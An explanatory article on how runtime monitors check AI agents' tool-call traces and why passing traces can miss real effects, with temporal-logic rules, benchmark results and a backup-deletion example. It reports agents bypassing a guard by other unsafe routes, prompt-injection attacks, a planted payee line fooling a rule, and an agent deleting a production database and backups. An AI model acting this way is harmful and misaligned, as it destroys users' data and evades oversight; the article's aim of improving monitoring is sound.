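# The gap between an AI agent's recorded tool calls and its actual effects

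## What a tool-call trace records and what it leaves out

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to decide what to do and other software to do it. Such agents edit files, send messages, move money and change database records. The model itself produces only text, so it acts by writing tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to a program outside the model, with a name such as `delete_backup` and arguments such as a backup's identifier. The people responsible for an agent often judge its behaviour from the list of these calls, and researchers have built tools that automatically check the list against written rules. These rules constrain what the agent requests, but the people who write them usually care about what happened to the files, money or database, which can differ from what the agent requested.

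### The agent loop and its record

The harness is the software around the model. It sends the model a task, the history so far and a description of each available tool. When the model replies with a tool call, the harness runs the matching program and adds what the program returns to the next request. The model then responds again, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness stops the loop. An episode is one such run, from its first recorded event to its last.

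Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, split the record into call events, which hold a tool's name and arguments, and return events, which hold the name and the result. The ordered record of both is the trace. For an agent that tidies up old backups it might look like this:

| Position | Event | Content |
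| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | call | `list_backups()` |
| 1 | return | `mon`, `tue` |
| 2 | call | `request_approval(mon)` |
| 3 | return | granted |
| 4 | call | `delete_backup(mon)` |
| 5 | return | ok |

Monitor designs differ in what counts as an event. ContrAgent, the monitor presented in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), gives each agent action one position in the trace and fills in the result when the tool returns. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) describes a monitor for Google's Agent Development Kit that advances one step just before each tool runs, so it records a call before the call has any effect. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) reduces a chain of four calls (`search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion`, `delete`) to two events, an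 approval and a destructive action.

A trace of this kind does not contain the world state, which is everything outside the model that its actions can change, such as files, database rows, sent messages and settings. An effect is a change that an action makes to the world state. Fu and colleagues represent a full execution as a sequence of events paired with a sequence of environment states σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, …, where σⱼ is the state after the j-th completed call. A tool-call trace is only the first of these sequences. Real systems have large file systems, databases and running processes, and capturing all of them after every step is often impractical, so evaluators tend to rely on text logs and a check of the final state.

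In one example, an agent runs a script called `audit.py` during a document-editing task. Besides its advertised job, the script creates a directory without authorisation, and a later clean-up step removes it. The log records only that the agent ran `audit.py`, and the final state contains no sign of the directory. Recording returned results helps only partly, because a result contains only what the tool's programmer chose to send back. If `delete_backup` returns "ok", for example, that result does not list what else was deleted with the backup.

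### Temporal logic over finite traces

Rules about the order of events are usually written in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to the ordinary "and", "not" and "if". Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977 for reasoning about programs. His logic describes infinite sequences, but an agent's episode ends, so many agent monitors use the finite-trace version that De Giacomo and Vardi examined in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*.

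At each position in the trace, some basic statements are true, for instance that the event is a `delete_backup` call or that it grants an approval. Let φ be any statement. The definitions below follow *Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a browser game that teaches the logic.

- G φ ("always") is true at a position if φ is true there and at every later position up to the last. Example: G ¬delete_backup means that the agent never calls `delete_backup` in the episode.
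- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true there or at some later position. Example: F approved means that an approval arrives before the episode ends.
- O φ ("once in the past") is true if φ is true there or at some earlier position. Example: O approved is true at position 4 of the table, because an approval arrived at position 3.

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at the first position. O checks only the current and earlier positions, and no events precede the first, so an approval rule places O inside G, which applies the check at every event. Because O includes the current position, a deletion call could satisfy its own precondition if the tool let the agent pass `approved=true` as an argument and the monitor treated that as an approval.

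People write rules to check recorded traces. For example, the *AgentLTL* framework (2026) tests whether a search came before the final answer, whether the agent called `read_file` at all, and whether every entity in the answer appears in some tool result.

### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) sorts properties of this kind into two classes. A safety property prohibits some "bad thing". A run that violates it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation. A liveness property requires some "good thing", and any partial run can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. The paper also proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A refund rule in Xiao and colleagues combines both. The agent must obtain an approval at some point, which is liveness, and must not issue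 a refund before then, which is safety.

A monitor can detect some violations during a run and others only when the run ends. A program that reads proposed calls can block the first one that breaks a safety property. But G(refund → F confirmation), which requires a confirmation after each refund, cannot fail mid-run because the confirmation may still come. ContrAgent reports a failure only if the session closes without it. De Giacomo and Vardi find the word "liveness" not fully appropriate for finite traces, because the end of the trace determines whether such a property holds.

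Temporal logic formulas can change meaning when they are applied to finite runs instead of infinite ones. Over an infinite run, G F φ means that φ keeps recurring, but over a finite run it means only that φ is true at the last event. Any episode that ends with a check-in would therefore satisfy a rule meant to make an agent check in regularly.

### The backup example

Consider a company that lets an agent look after a server. The agent can list backups, ask the owner for approval, delete a backup, change how long the backup service keeps its copies, delete disk volumes and run shell commands. The owner wants one assurance: no backup is removed without approval. This is an outcome claim, a statement about effects and the world state. An engineer turns it into a trace property, a condition on recorded events:

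G(delete_backup → O approved)

Every `delete_backup` call must have an approval for that same backup at or before it, so approval for Monday's backup does not cover Tuesday's. Kekatos and colleagues check recorded runs against a formula of the same form, with a variable that matches each destructive action to its own approval. The rule is a safety property, and both the trace in the table above and an episode with no approvals and no deletions satisfy it.

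A record of tool calls may not show whether a user approved an action. Kekatos and colleagues counted explicit approvals in three collections of agent runs that safety researchers use as benchmarks, and found them in 0 of 6,899 runs in AgentDojo, 6 of 483 in STAC and 2 of 571 in R-Judge. AgentDojo gives the agent a single user message and then leaves it to work alone, so no one has a chance to approve a proposal. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires the agent to ask before it changes anything, the user gives permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. But that permission is in the user's messages, and none of the benchmark's 26 tools is an approval tool, so a record of tool calls alone would omit it.

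If the trace doesn't record approvals, a rule like the engineer's bans the action outright. The five rules that Kekatos and colleagues tried for deletions, payments, exports and similar actions flagged 29.3% of AgentDojo's benign runs. The backup example avoids this problem because approvals enter the trace through `request_approval`.

The rule checks for only one tool name, `delete_backup`. It would be equivalent to the owner's claim only if, among other conditions, every removal of a backup appeared in the trace as a `delete_backup` call. When an episode contains no such call, the "if" part of the formula is false at every position, so the trace satisfies the rule whatever happened to the backups. Nobody approves anything in any of the five episodes below.

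| Episode | Recorded call and result | Rule | Monday's backup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shell command | `run_shell("rm /backups/mon.tar")`, exit code 0 | holds | gone |
| Retention setting | `set_retention(days=1)`, updated | holds | gone by morning |
| Disk volume | `delete_volume(vol-7)`, ok | holds | gone |
| Colleague's script | `list_backups()`, `mon`, `tue` | holds | gone |
| Refused deletion | `delete_backup(mon)`, permission denied | broken | still there |

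With the shell command, the agent bypasses the backup service and removes the underlying file. Someone reading the trace would notice the `rm`. If the agent had put the same line into a script and run `tidy.sh`, the trace would contain only a file name and an exit code, much as it did for `audit.py`. An agent could plausibly try a second route when the first is blocked. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment on τ-bench in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. The review cautions that this result comes from a single study that nobody has replicated.

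A change to the retention setting takes effect after a delay. To free some disk space, the agent tells the service to keep backups for one day instead of thirty, and it finishes its task in the afternoon. Overnight, the service's usual expiry job deletes every backup older than a day, including Monday's. No agent is running by then, and the trace ended hours earlier with the call that changed the setting, so a monitor's verdict on that trace doesn't cover the deletion.

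In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) quotes the founder's account that the agent deleted the production database and all volume-level backups in a single call to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026), the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and Railway's interface let one call delete both without confirmation. A rule that flagged only calls to a backup-deletion tool would probably have missed this call.

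Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, although the loss had looked final. Whether the deletion was permanent depended on what the provider still had, and no one could have determined that from the agent's call.

In the episode with the colleague's script, the agent only lists the backups. While it is working, the script, which the colleague wrote months ago, runs on schedule and removes Monday's backup. The owner's claim is still false, because it applies no matter who removes a backup. Anyone who compared the backups before and after the episode would find one missing and might well blame the agent.

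In the refused deletion, the agent calls `delete_backup` without asking first, and the service rejects the request because the agent's credentials do not allow deletions. The call breaks the rule, which, being a safety property, stays broken for the rest of the episode. But Monday's backup is untouched, so the owner's claim holds. Fu and colleagues give a similar case, in which malicious code tries to download malware with `curl` on a machine where that program is not installed. They want evaluators to distinguish whether someone persuaded the model to attempt a risky action, whether the action ran, and whether the harm occurred.

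The rule violation is still useful to the owner because it shows that the agent tried to delete something. If the rule counted only deletions that return "ok", a review of old logs would no longer flag this episode. But a monitor that must stop a bad call cannot use that version of the rule, because it has to decide before the tool runs and returns a result.

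## Stating the claim about outcomes and what it requires of the trace

Anyone who designs or judges a check like the backup rule should first write down the outcome claim and the trace property separately. They can then list what must be true of the tools, the server and its users for the trace property to imply the outcome claim.

Public descriptions of agent systems give limited help with that list. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) audited 63 papers, manuals and other public documents about agents. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 of them, but a validator independent of the agent was clearly visible in only 4. Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their detail and could not see undisclosed controls, so these counts don't measure how common such validators are in practice.

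### Writing the outcome claim

An outcome claim should be precise enough that someone with full access to the server could decide whether it is true without reading the trace. "No backup was removed without approval" leaves several things open. It doesn't specify whether a backup counts as removed if the provider can still restore it, as Railway did for PocketOS. It also leaves open whose removals count, whether one approval can cover several backups, and when the claim stops applying. A tighter version might be:

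> From 9:00 on Monday until 9:00 on Wednesday, no backup disappears from the backup service, whoever or whatever removes it, unless the owner has already approved removing that particular backup.

This version doesn't mention any tool. If the name `delete_backup` appears in an outcome claim, the engineer has probably written the trace property twice.

### Six conditions

Six conditions can stand between a trace property and an outcome claim:

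- Coverage: every route to the effect produces an event in the trace. A route is any path to the effect, whether or not a named tool exists for it.
- Faithful calls: each call does what its specification describes. A `refund` call that returns "ok" has created a refund for the stated order and amount.
- Frame conditions: each call changes nothing beyond what its specification lists. A call that compresses logs, for example, leaves the backups alone.
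- Known outcomes: the trace shows whether each call took effect. A timeout doesn't, because the service may have carried out the request before the connection failed.
- Attribution: someone can tell which changes the agent caused and which came from other people or programs.
- Late effects: the check covers changes that arrive after the agent's last call, up to a stated deadline.

For the backup rule, suppose Monday's backup disappears before the deadline. Coverage implies that a recorded call removed it, even if the removal came hours after that call. The frame conditions imply that only `delete_backup(mon)` could have done so. The trace property then requires an approval for Monday's backup at or before that call, and if `request_approval` is faithful, the owner really gave it.

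This argument fails on the example server. `set_retention`, `delete_volume` and `run_shell` can all remove backups, so nobody can truthfully specify that they leave backups alone. The engineer has to remove these tools, restrict them or extend the rule to them. Coverage also fails, because the colleague's scheduled script removes a backup without producing any event in the agent's trace.

The table shows which conditions each kind of claim needs.

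| Claim | Coverage | Faithful calls | Frame conditions | Known outcomes | Attribution | Late effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent requested approval before it called `delete_backup` | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| The refund was issued | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| The agent's retention change removed Monday's backup | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The customer received exactly one refund | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
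| No backup was removed without approval | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The agent removed no backup without approval | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The claims in the last two rows differ in whose actions they cover. If the claim covers everyone, the record must include the colleague's script and every other program that can reach the backups. If it covers only the agent, the record can omit the colleague's routes to the backups, but someone must decide whether the overnight expiry job, which followed the agent's retention setting, counts as the agent's action.

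An engineer can sometimes replace a condition with a cautious assumption. For the backup claim, a monitor can count every attempted deletion as a deletion and every unanswered approval request as a refusal. It will then raise some false alarms, but it won't miss an unapproved deletion because an outcome is unknown. This doesn't work for the refund claim, because assuming the worst about a timed-out refund means giving up the claim.

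Some trace properties have names that suggest outcomes. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) defines a trace as "effect-safe" if every destructive call follows a proposal that the user confirmed, the agent never repeats a write when doing so would have a further effect, and the agent reads the relevant state before each write. A program can check these conditions from the trace because developers declare in advance what kind of effect each tool has. The paper classes sending an email as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though the mailbox only gains a message. But if a developer declared `set_retention` to be an ordinary write, an agent could shorten the retention period without confirmation and still produce an effect-safe trace.

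### Claims of presence and claims of absence

"The refund was issued" is a claim of presence. To support it, the engineer finds one successful `refund` call and argues that it produced a refund. Other tools and other people's scripts don't matter. Later events don't matter either, because a refund that is reversed was still issued. If doubt remains, the engineer can look up that refund in the payment system.

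The call does have to contain the right details. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined wrong arguments that still fit a tool's required format, as a mistyped order number might. When a call with such an argument ran, the agent failed two thirds of the tasks it would otherwise have solved. Format checks don't catch these errors, so a refund claim should name the order and the amount.

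"No backup was removed without approval" is a claim of absence. To support it, the engineer must consider every route by which a backup could have been removed and show that each removal would have appeared in the trace as a `delete_backup` call. This reverses the argument for the refund claim, which only has to show that one recorded call led to an effect. If the engineer overlooks a single route, the argument fails. Each new tool or user account can add a route, and an unapproved removal can make the claim false at any time until its deadline. Whether a monitor can reach any verdict when part of the environment is hidden is a separate formal question.

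Many ordinary claims are about both what happened and what didn't. "The customer received exactly one refund" means that a refund exists and that no second one does. A successful refund call supports only the first part, because an employee could have issued another refund by hand.

Claims of absence are also true when there was nothing to check, which can inflate a pass rate. For example, an *AgentLTL* rule requires every entity in an answer to appear in some tool result. An agent that refuses to answer names no entities, so it satisfies the rule. *AgentLTL* reports that when the model Gemma-4-31B was told to answer only from retrieved evidence, the share of answers that were correct and satisfied the rule rose from 0% to 3.4%, and the share that satisfied the rule but were incorrect rose from 1.6% to 9.7%. Across the models, most of the added passes were refusals. Anyone reporting how often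 agents pass such a rule should also report how often there was something to check.

A broken rule doesn't by itself prove that the outcome claim is false. The deletion call must also have removed something, which the refused deletion did not, and the owner must not have approved the removal through a channel that the trace omits, such as the user messages in τ-bench. Even an unapproved removal may do no harm if the file was a duplicate that nobody needed.

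### What two trace languages can express

*AgentLTL* records each call as a name, arguments, a returned result and a position. A formula can require that the agent called `search` with a particular query, that a call returned a particular value, or that the agent processed every item in a list. A formula can refer to a file's contents only if they appear in an argument or a returned result.

The framework turns a set of such constraints into a compliance score:

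C = 1 − (total weight of violated constraints) / (total weight of all constraints)

A score of 1 means the agent satisfied every constraint. In the paper's harness study, the constraints came from a correct reference run of each task. Constraints on the overall order of calls had a weight of 4, and constraints on exact arguments had a weight of 1, so the score mainly measures whether the agent followed the reference procedure.

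The study covered seven models on 12 workflow templates at five levels of difficulty, with 360 runs per model in each of three settings. In the baseline, agents ran freely and received a score afterwards. "Block-and-warn" stopped a call that broke a constraint but let it through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. "Soft-block" ended the run after three violations of the same constraint, which prevented the agent from recovering. Block-and-warn raised average compliance for five of the seven models, for example from 0.596 to 0.867 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Soft-block lowered it for three, including Kimi-K2.6, which fell from 0.831 to 0.724.

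Compliance and correctness often diverged. In the baseline, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of tasks correctly with a compliance score of 0.735, while Qwen3-Next-80B answered only 43.3% correctly but scored 0.874 on compliance. Neither measure covers the world state. The study's eight tools perform fixed integer arithmetic and store nothing between calls, so an agent can't damage anything with them. *AgentLTL* leaves open whether the results apply to tools that sometimes fail partway.

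*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which can also read the state behind the tools. Each event contains the tool, its input, some state information read just before the call, and the output. The tool's developers supply small read-only programs, called projection functions, that provide the state information.

One of their examples is a shop whose policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A customer who paid by credit card insists on a refund to PayPal. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, although its instructions included the policy. The original payment method may not appear anywhere in the agent's calls and results, so Agent-C reads it from the order and checks this condition before the refund tool runs:

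`state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true || contains(payment, "gift_card")`

The symbol `||` means "or". With this check in place, the agent refused and passed the case to a human. But the second half of the condition is looser than the policy because it accepts any payment identifier that contains "gift_card". The shop therefore still relies on the refund tool to reject a card that doesn't exist.

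Projection functions bring a check closer to outcomes because the monitor no longer has to rely on the agent's account of an order. But they read the state before a call, so they test whether the call is allowed and don't show what it did. The check before a later call can partly fill this gap. With a suitable projection function, a rule could let the agent send a "your refund is complete" email only if the payment system already contains the refund. That would test a claim of presence directly, but Agent-C never reads the state after the agent's last call, because no later call triggers a check.

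Kamath and colleagues also assume that no other process changes the tools' state, an assumption the colleague's script would break. Their soundness theorem applies to the trace. If the trace so far satisfies the rules, it still satisfies them after Agent-C releases another call. They also judged harm by the calls an agent made. For each of 17 adversarial shop tasks they wrote, they listed the sequence of calls that would count as malicious. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was harmful in 29.41% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it, but an agent that did the same damage through calls missing from the list would have scored as harmless.

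Approvals in this experiment have the same weakness as `approved=true`, because the researchers recorded them through an added tool, `action_confirmed`, that the agent could call without asking the user.

A record can also include the state before and after a call. *Contract2Tool* (2026) stores both states, along with the tool, its arguments, its output and whether the call succeeded. It compares the two states to learn what each tool changes, and its experiments use controlled, successful runs. On a shared server, the same comparison would also pick up changes that other people made during the call.

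### A test on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested how much can be checked from existing recordings. They replayed stored agent runs through MonPoly, a program that checks temporal rules over events containing data, without rerunning the agents. AgentDojo's runs include attacks that plant instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. STAC's chains consist of calls that look harmless individually, but each chain ends in a harmful step. The five approval rules covered deletions, payments, exports, switching off protections, and changing devices or settings. The researchers assigned tools to these groups by keywords in the tools' names, such as "delete" or "transfer".

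The rules flagged the harmful last step in 347 STAC chains (71.8%). The other 136 chains ended in actions outside the five groups, such as edits to spam rules or calendars. For AgentDojo, the researchers analysed 6,680 attacked runs of GPT-4o in detail and compared the flags with the benchmark's labels for whether the attacker's task succeeded. The right-hand column and the totals for unflagged runs follow from their figures by subtraction.

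| | Attack succeeded | Attack failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one rule broken | 1,354 | 938 |
| No rule broken | 577 | 3,811 |

About 41% of the flagged runs contained an attack that failed. Some of those flags may come from the user's legitimate task, because legitimate and fraudulent payments can use the same tool. The attack succeeded in 577 runs that broke no rule, about 13% of the unflagged runs. These proportions depend on how many attacks the benchmark contains and would be different in ordinary use, but the dataset contains both kinds of mismatch between rule and outcome.

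The researchers note that a simple keyword list would have given the same verdicts because the recordings contain almost no approvals. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of benign runs. A more specific rule flagged a transfer only if the payee had never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every unapproved payment, this rule reduced flags on benign banking runs from 44.0% to 24.0%, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 benign banking runs for GPT-4o, but the reduction in flags on benign runs also held when the researchers pooled runs from many models.

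The payee rule depends on a trustworthy history. When the researchers added one line that presented the attacker as a known payee, 94.0% of the flagged banking runs passed. They then changed the rule to accept a payee only from the response to a lookup the agent had made. None of the planted lines worked against this version, and its detection rate was unchanged. The revised rule would still fail against an attacker who controlled the system that answers the lookup.

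The study could not observe several things needed to support a claim about outcomes. None of the recordings contains real timestamps, structured state from before and after a call, or a marker of whether an action is reversible. AgentDojo's labels indicate whether the attacker's task succeeded, but not what else the calls changed. Because the study did not rerun any agents, it also could not test what an agent would have done after a monitor blocked it. An obligation fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks, which would have given a live monitor a chance to intervene.

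### When the procedure is the requirement

Someone might object that organisations often want to check the procedure itself. *AgentLTL* gives the example of a medical triage agent that skips a required check for contraindications (reasons a treatment could harm a particular patient). The agent has acted wrongly even if its recommendation is sound. A bank may likewise require a second signature on every large payment, including those that would have been fine without one.

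In such cases, the trace can answer the question. In *MENTOR* (2026), a written manual determines which traces are acceptable. *MENTOR* translates the manual into rules about the order of calls and the permitted arguments, and it blocks the agent's final `done` call while required steps are missing. The trace doesn't have to support any conclusion about the world state, so the six conditions don't apply, but it must still record the steps accurately. *MENTOR* uses a language model to label the task and some tool outputs, and a wrong label could produce a wrong verdict.

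A trace can also be enough when the agent gives an answer and changes nothing. According to *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, if the tools are deterministic or can be replayed, an evaluator can work out the right observation and check the answer against it.

The objection doesn't cover every rule that sounds procedural. "The agent never read the patient's psychiatric notes" is a claim that something didn't happen, so the trace has to cover every way the agent could have opened the notes, since it might have used a shell. To decide which kind of requirement they have, designers can ask the owner whether an episode would be acceptable if the agent followed every step and the bad outcome happened anyway. A compliance officer checking for second signatures might accept it, but the owner of the backups would not, because an approval request in the log is little use if Monday's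 backup is gone.

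## What a monitor can conclude when part of the environment is hidden

When the colleague's script removes Monday's backup, the agent's trace doesn't change. A monitor that reads only this trace has the same input whether or not the script ran, so it can justify a verdict only if that verdict is right in both cases. Runtime verification, the study of how to check programs while they run, has precise definitions for this situation. Under these definitions, one kind of hidden removal is enough to leave the monitor without a verdict on the backup claim in the very episodes where the owner gave approval.

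### Runs that leave the same trace

An observation map, obs, is a function that takes everything that happened in a run and returns the part that an observer sees. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) calls two runs u and v indistinguishable if obs(u) = obs(v). On the example server, a full run includes every approval, every removal by anyone, and the nightly expiry job. The map keeps only the agent's calls and their results.

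Two runs can leave the same trace even though the owner's claim is true of only one of them. In the first run, the owner approves the removal of Monday's backup and the agent deletes it. In the second, the colleague's script removed the backup an hour earlier, but the owner doesn't know this and approves the removal, and the agent calls `delete_backup`. If the service returns "ok" even when there is nothing left to delete, as some storage services do so that clients can safely repeat a request, both traces show an approval followed by a successful deletion. Timeouts also produce such pairs.

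In Bollig's basic setting, the observer sees at least a blank for every step of the system, so it can count hidden steps. A harness records nothing, not even a blank, when someone else's script runs, so applying these definitions to agents requires the variant Bollig calls asynchronous, in which hidden events produce no observation.

Standard monitors also treat a missing entry as false. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, describe a rover that inspects waste barrels for cuts. If an event doesn't report a cut, the monitor counts the barrel as intact, although a faulty sensor would also leave the entry missing. Ferrando and Malvone split each basic statement into two, "known to be true" and "known to be false", so that a statement counts as unknown when neither is recorded. The backup rule also needs to distinguish false from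 unknown.

Part of the observation map is software, which can have bugs. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools by keywords in their names. At first they counted "ack" as a sign of approval, which matched unrelated Slack tools. They also counted some read-only calls as approvals or payments. After they fixed both errors, their rules flagged 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks, up from 61.6%.

A monitor could not recover the missing events by learning more about the model. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) discusses monitors that can't inspect a language model's reasoning, but even a full transcript of the agent's reasoning wouldn't mention the colleague's script.

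### Three verdicts

In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011) gave temporal logic three truth values for runs still in progress. A formula is true if every continuation satisfies it, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. One of their examples is a rule that nothing bad may happen before a program calls its `init` function. If nothing bad has happened by the time the program calls `init`, the rule is permanently true. They argue that having only two truth values misleads testers, who need to know whether a rule that hasn't been broken still could be.

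Their monitor sees every event. Bollig extends the idea to hidden events by including every run that fits the observations. Let C(t) be the set of complete runs that the system could produce and that could have begun with the trace t. For a property φ, a sound monitor reports

- true, if every run in C(t) satisfies φ;
- false, if no run in C(t) satisfies φ;
- undecided, otherwise.

New events can only remove runs from C(t), so a "true" or "false" verdict never changes.

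A monitor's verdict can be undecided because of what may still happen or because of what may already have happened unseen. Waiting can resolve only the first kind of uncertainty. The owner's claim expires at 9:00 on Wednesday. If the trace were certain to include every removal and showed none by then, the monitor could report "true". But if the script may have run unseen, the verdict stays undecided even after the deadline.

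*Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) describes a refinement that splits "inconclusive" into "currently true" and "currently false". Under the engineer's rule, an episode without a `delete_backup` call is "currently true". Shortening that to "true" would wrongly present a statement about the trace so far as a guarantee.

### Monitorability

Monitoring a property is worthwhile only if a verdict remains possible. Under the usual definition, from Pnueli and Zaks (2006), a property is monitorable if every finite observation has some extension that gives a definite verdict. The rule that an agent must keep checking in forever is not monitorable, because any finite record can continue with more check-ins or with none. When the monitor sees every event, all safety properties are monitorable, and Bauer and colleagues show that some non-safety properties are too.

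For the backup rule, take a single backup that exists when the trace begins, and write the owner's claim as

G(removed → O approved)

Suppose the trace contains approvals and `delete_backup` calls, and the backup is gone after each `delete_backup` call. If these calls are the only way to remove the backup, the claim that every removal has an approval before it is monitorable. While the trace contains neither event, either could come next. A deletion would make the claim false, and an approval would make it permanently true because every later removal would come after that approval.

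If the colleague's script can remove the backup without leaving an event, the backup may already be gone when an approval is recorded. A later deletion returns "ok" either way, as does every repeat. No extension of the trace gives a definite verdict, so the property is no longer monitorable. Researchers call a trace like this an ugly prefix.

This result depends on what the service returns. If it returned "not found" for a missing backup, a successful deletion would show that the backup had existed until then, and the monitor could report "true".

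### Tracking the possible states

A monitor can compute these verdicts without listing whole runs, by keeping a set of the states that the world might be in. For one backup, three states are enough:

- intact: the backup exists and nobody has approved its removal;
- approved: the owner gave approval while the backup still existed, so the claim is true whatever happens next;
- violated: the backup disappeared before any approval, so the claim is false.

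The monitor starts with every possible initial state. When it observes an event, it first adds the states that hidden events could have led to since the last observation. It then discards the states in which the observed event could not have occurred and updates the others. It reports "true" if only "approved" remains, "false" if only "violated" remains, and "undecided" otherwise.

When the script runs unseen, the set of possible states starts as {intact}. The script may act before an approval arrives, so the set grows to {intact, violated}. The approval changes "intact" to "approved" and leaves "violated" unchanged, giving {approved, violated}. A deletion changes neither state, so the monitor still cannot determine whether a violation has occurred.

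| Trace so far | If the trace shows every removal | If a hidden removal can occur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No approval, no deletion | intact: undecided | intact or violated: undecided |
| Deletion without approval | violated: false | violated: false |
| Approval | approved: true | approved or violated: undecided |
| Approval, then deletion | approved: true | approved or violated: undecided |

### Reading the inventory before an approval

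The engineer can repair the monitor by having the harness list the backups immediately before it accepts an approval. Suppose the set is {intact, violated} when the list arrives. If the list includes Monday's backup, only "intact" remains, and the approval changes it to "approved", so the verdict is "true". If the backup is missing, only "violated" remains and the verdict is "false". Every approval now settles the claim, so the property is monitorable again.

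The repair relies on several assumptions:

- The backup existed when the trace began. Otherwise its absence doesn't show that anyone removed it.
- The list is complete and current. A cached list could still show a backup that the script removed a minute earlier.
- The listed backup is the original. If someone can create a new file called `mon`, the harness has to compare identifiers that the service never reuses.
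- Nothing removes the backup between the read and the approval.

The last assumption is the hardest to defend, because an owner may take hours to answer. The read should therefore happen just before the harness accepts the answer, so that only a moment separates the two. A second read just after the approval can cover that moment too. If the backup is still there, nobody removed it before the approval. But if it is missing, the script may have removed it legitimately just after the approval, so the second read can't replace the first.

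### Writing assumptions into the monitor

The list above is a small model of the server. In assumption-based monitoring, the designer writes such a model formally, and the monitor considers only runs that fit it. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can settle a claim about an unobserved event. Its example property requires an event a within the first 10 time units and no event b within the first 20, and the monitor can't observe b. Without a model, the monitor could never decide whether the property holds.

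They then assume that b never occurs in the first time unit or within 10 units after an a. Suppose the monitor detects an a at time 0, another between times 6 and 7, and a third between 15 and 16. The first a rules out b until time 10, the second until at least 16, and the third until at least 25. At time 16, the monitor can report "true".

A lock would do the same for the backups. If the service refused to remove any backup for ten minutes after someone listed it, a read at 9:00 and an approval at 9:06 would justify "true" without the engineer having to assume that nothing happens in between.

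Cimatti and colleagues add a fourth verdict, "out of model", for observations that no run permitted by the model can explain. In the backup example, one read might show the backup missing before any approval, and the next might show it present because the provider had restored it, as Railway did for PocketOS. No state in the model fits both reads, so the set of possible states is empty and the engineer has to correct the model.

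This verdict reveals a false assumption only when the observations contradict it. Suppose the engineer assumes that only the agent removes backups. When the colleague's script removes one, nothing in the trace contradicts the assumption, and the monitor reports "true" after the next approval. According to Cimatti and colleagues, assumptions can come from design models or from data collected while a system operates, but a company may have neither for a server where any employee can schedule a script.

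### Detecting a hidden fault in time

Monitorability requires only that a verdict remain possible, so a monitor may never reach one. Suppose the script removes the backup and the agent spends the rest of its episode compressing logs. Then no approval comes, the harness never reads the inventory, and the monitor never reports the removal.

Diagnosability is a stronger requirement, which Sampath and colleagues introduced in 1995 for systems with hidden faults. A system is diagnosable if, whenever a fault occurs, an observer can conclude within some fixed number D of further steps that it has occurred. Bollig shows that a bound D fails exactly when one run contains a fault at some step k, another contains no fault up to step k + D, and the two look the same to the observer until then.

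If the fault is an unapproved removal and the harness reads the inventory only before approvals, the log-compressing episode looks the same whether or not the script ran, so the monitor can't guarantee detection within any fixed number of events. If the harness also reads the inventory after every ten recorded events, each unapproved removal shows up within ten events, provided the episode lasts that long. The reads before approvals are still necessary because an approval could otherwise arrive between the removal and the next scheduled read, and the missing backup would then look like a legitimate deletion.

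For a single observer, diagnosability (detecting every fault within D steps) is equivalent to being able to confirm, as long as no fault has occurred, that none had occurred up to D steps ago. Regular reads can therefore support the claim "no unapproved removal up to the last check" as well as raise alarms. The equivalence does not hold when several monitors each see part of the system and draw conclusions separately, as can happen if one team checks the agent's trace and another checks the storage service's log.

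Given a finite model and a bound D, a program can test for diagnosability in polynomial time. Building the model is the difficult part, because it must include every kind of fault and what the observer would see after each one.

### Gaps in the record

Some records are incomplete because the logging system drops events, for example under heavy load. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) describes such losses with a loss model, which lists the original event sequences that could have produced each recorded symbol. The monitor then tracks the set of possible states and reports a violation only if every possible original run contains one.

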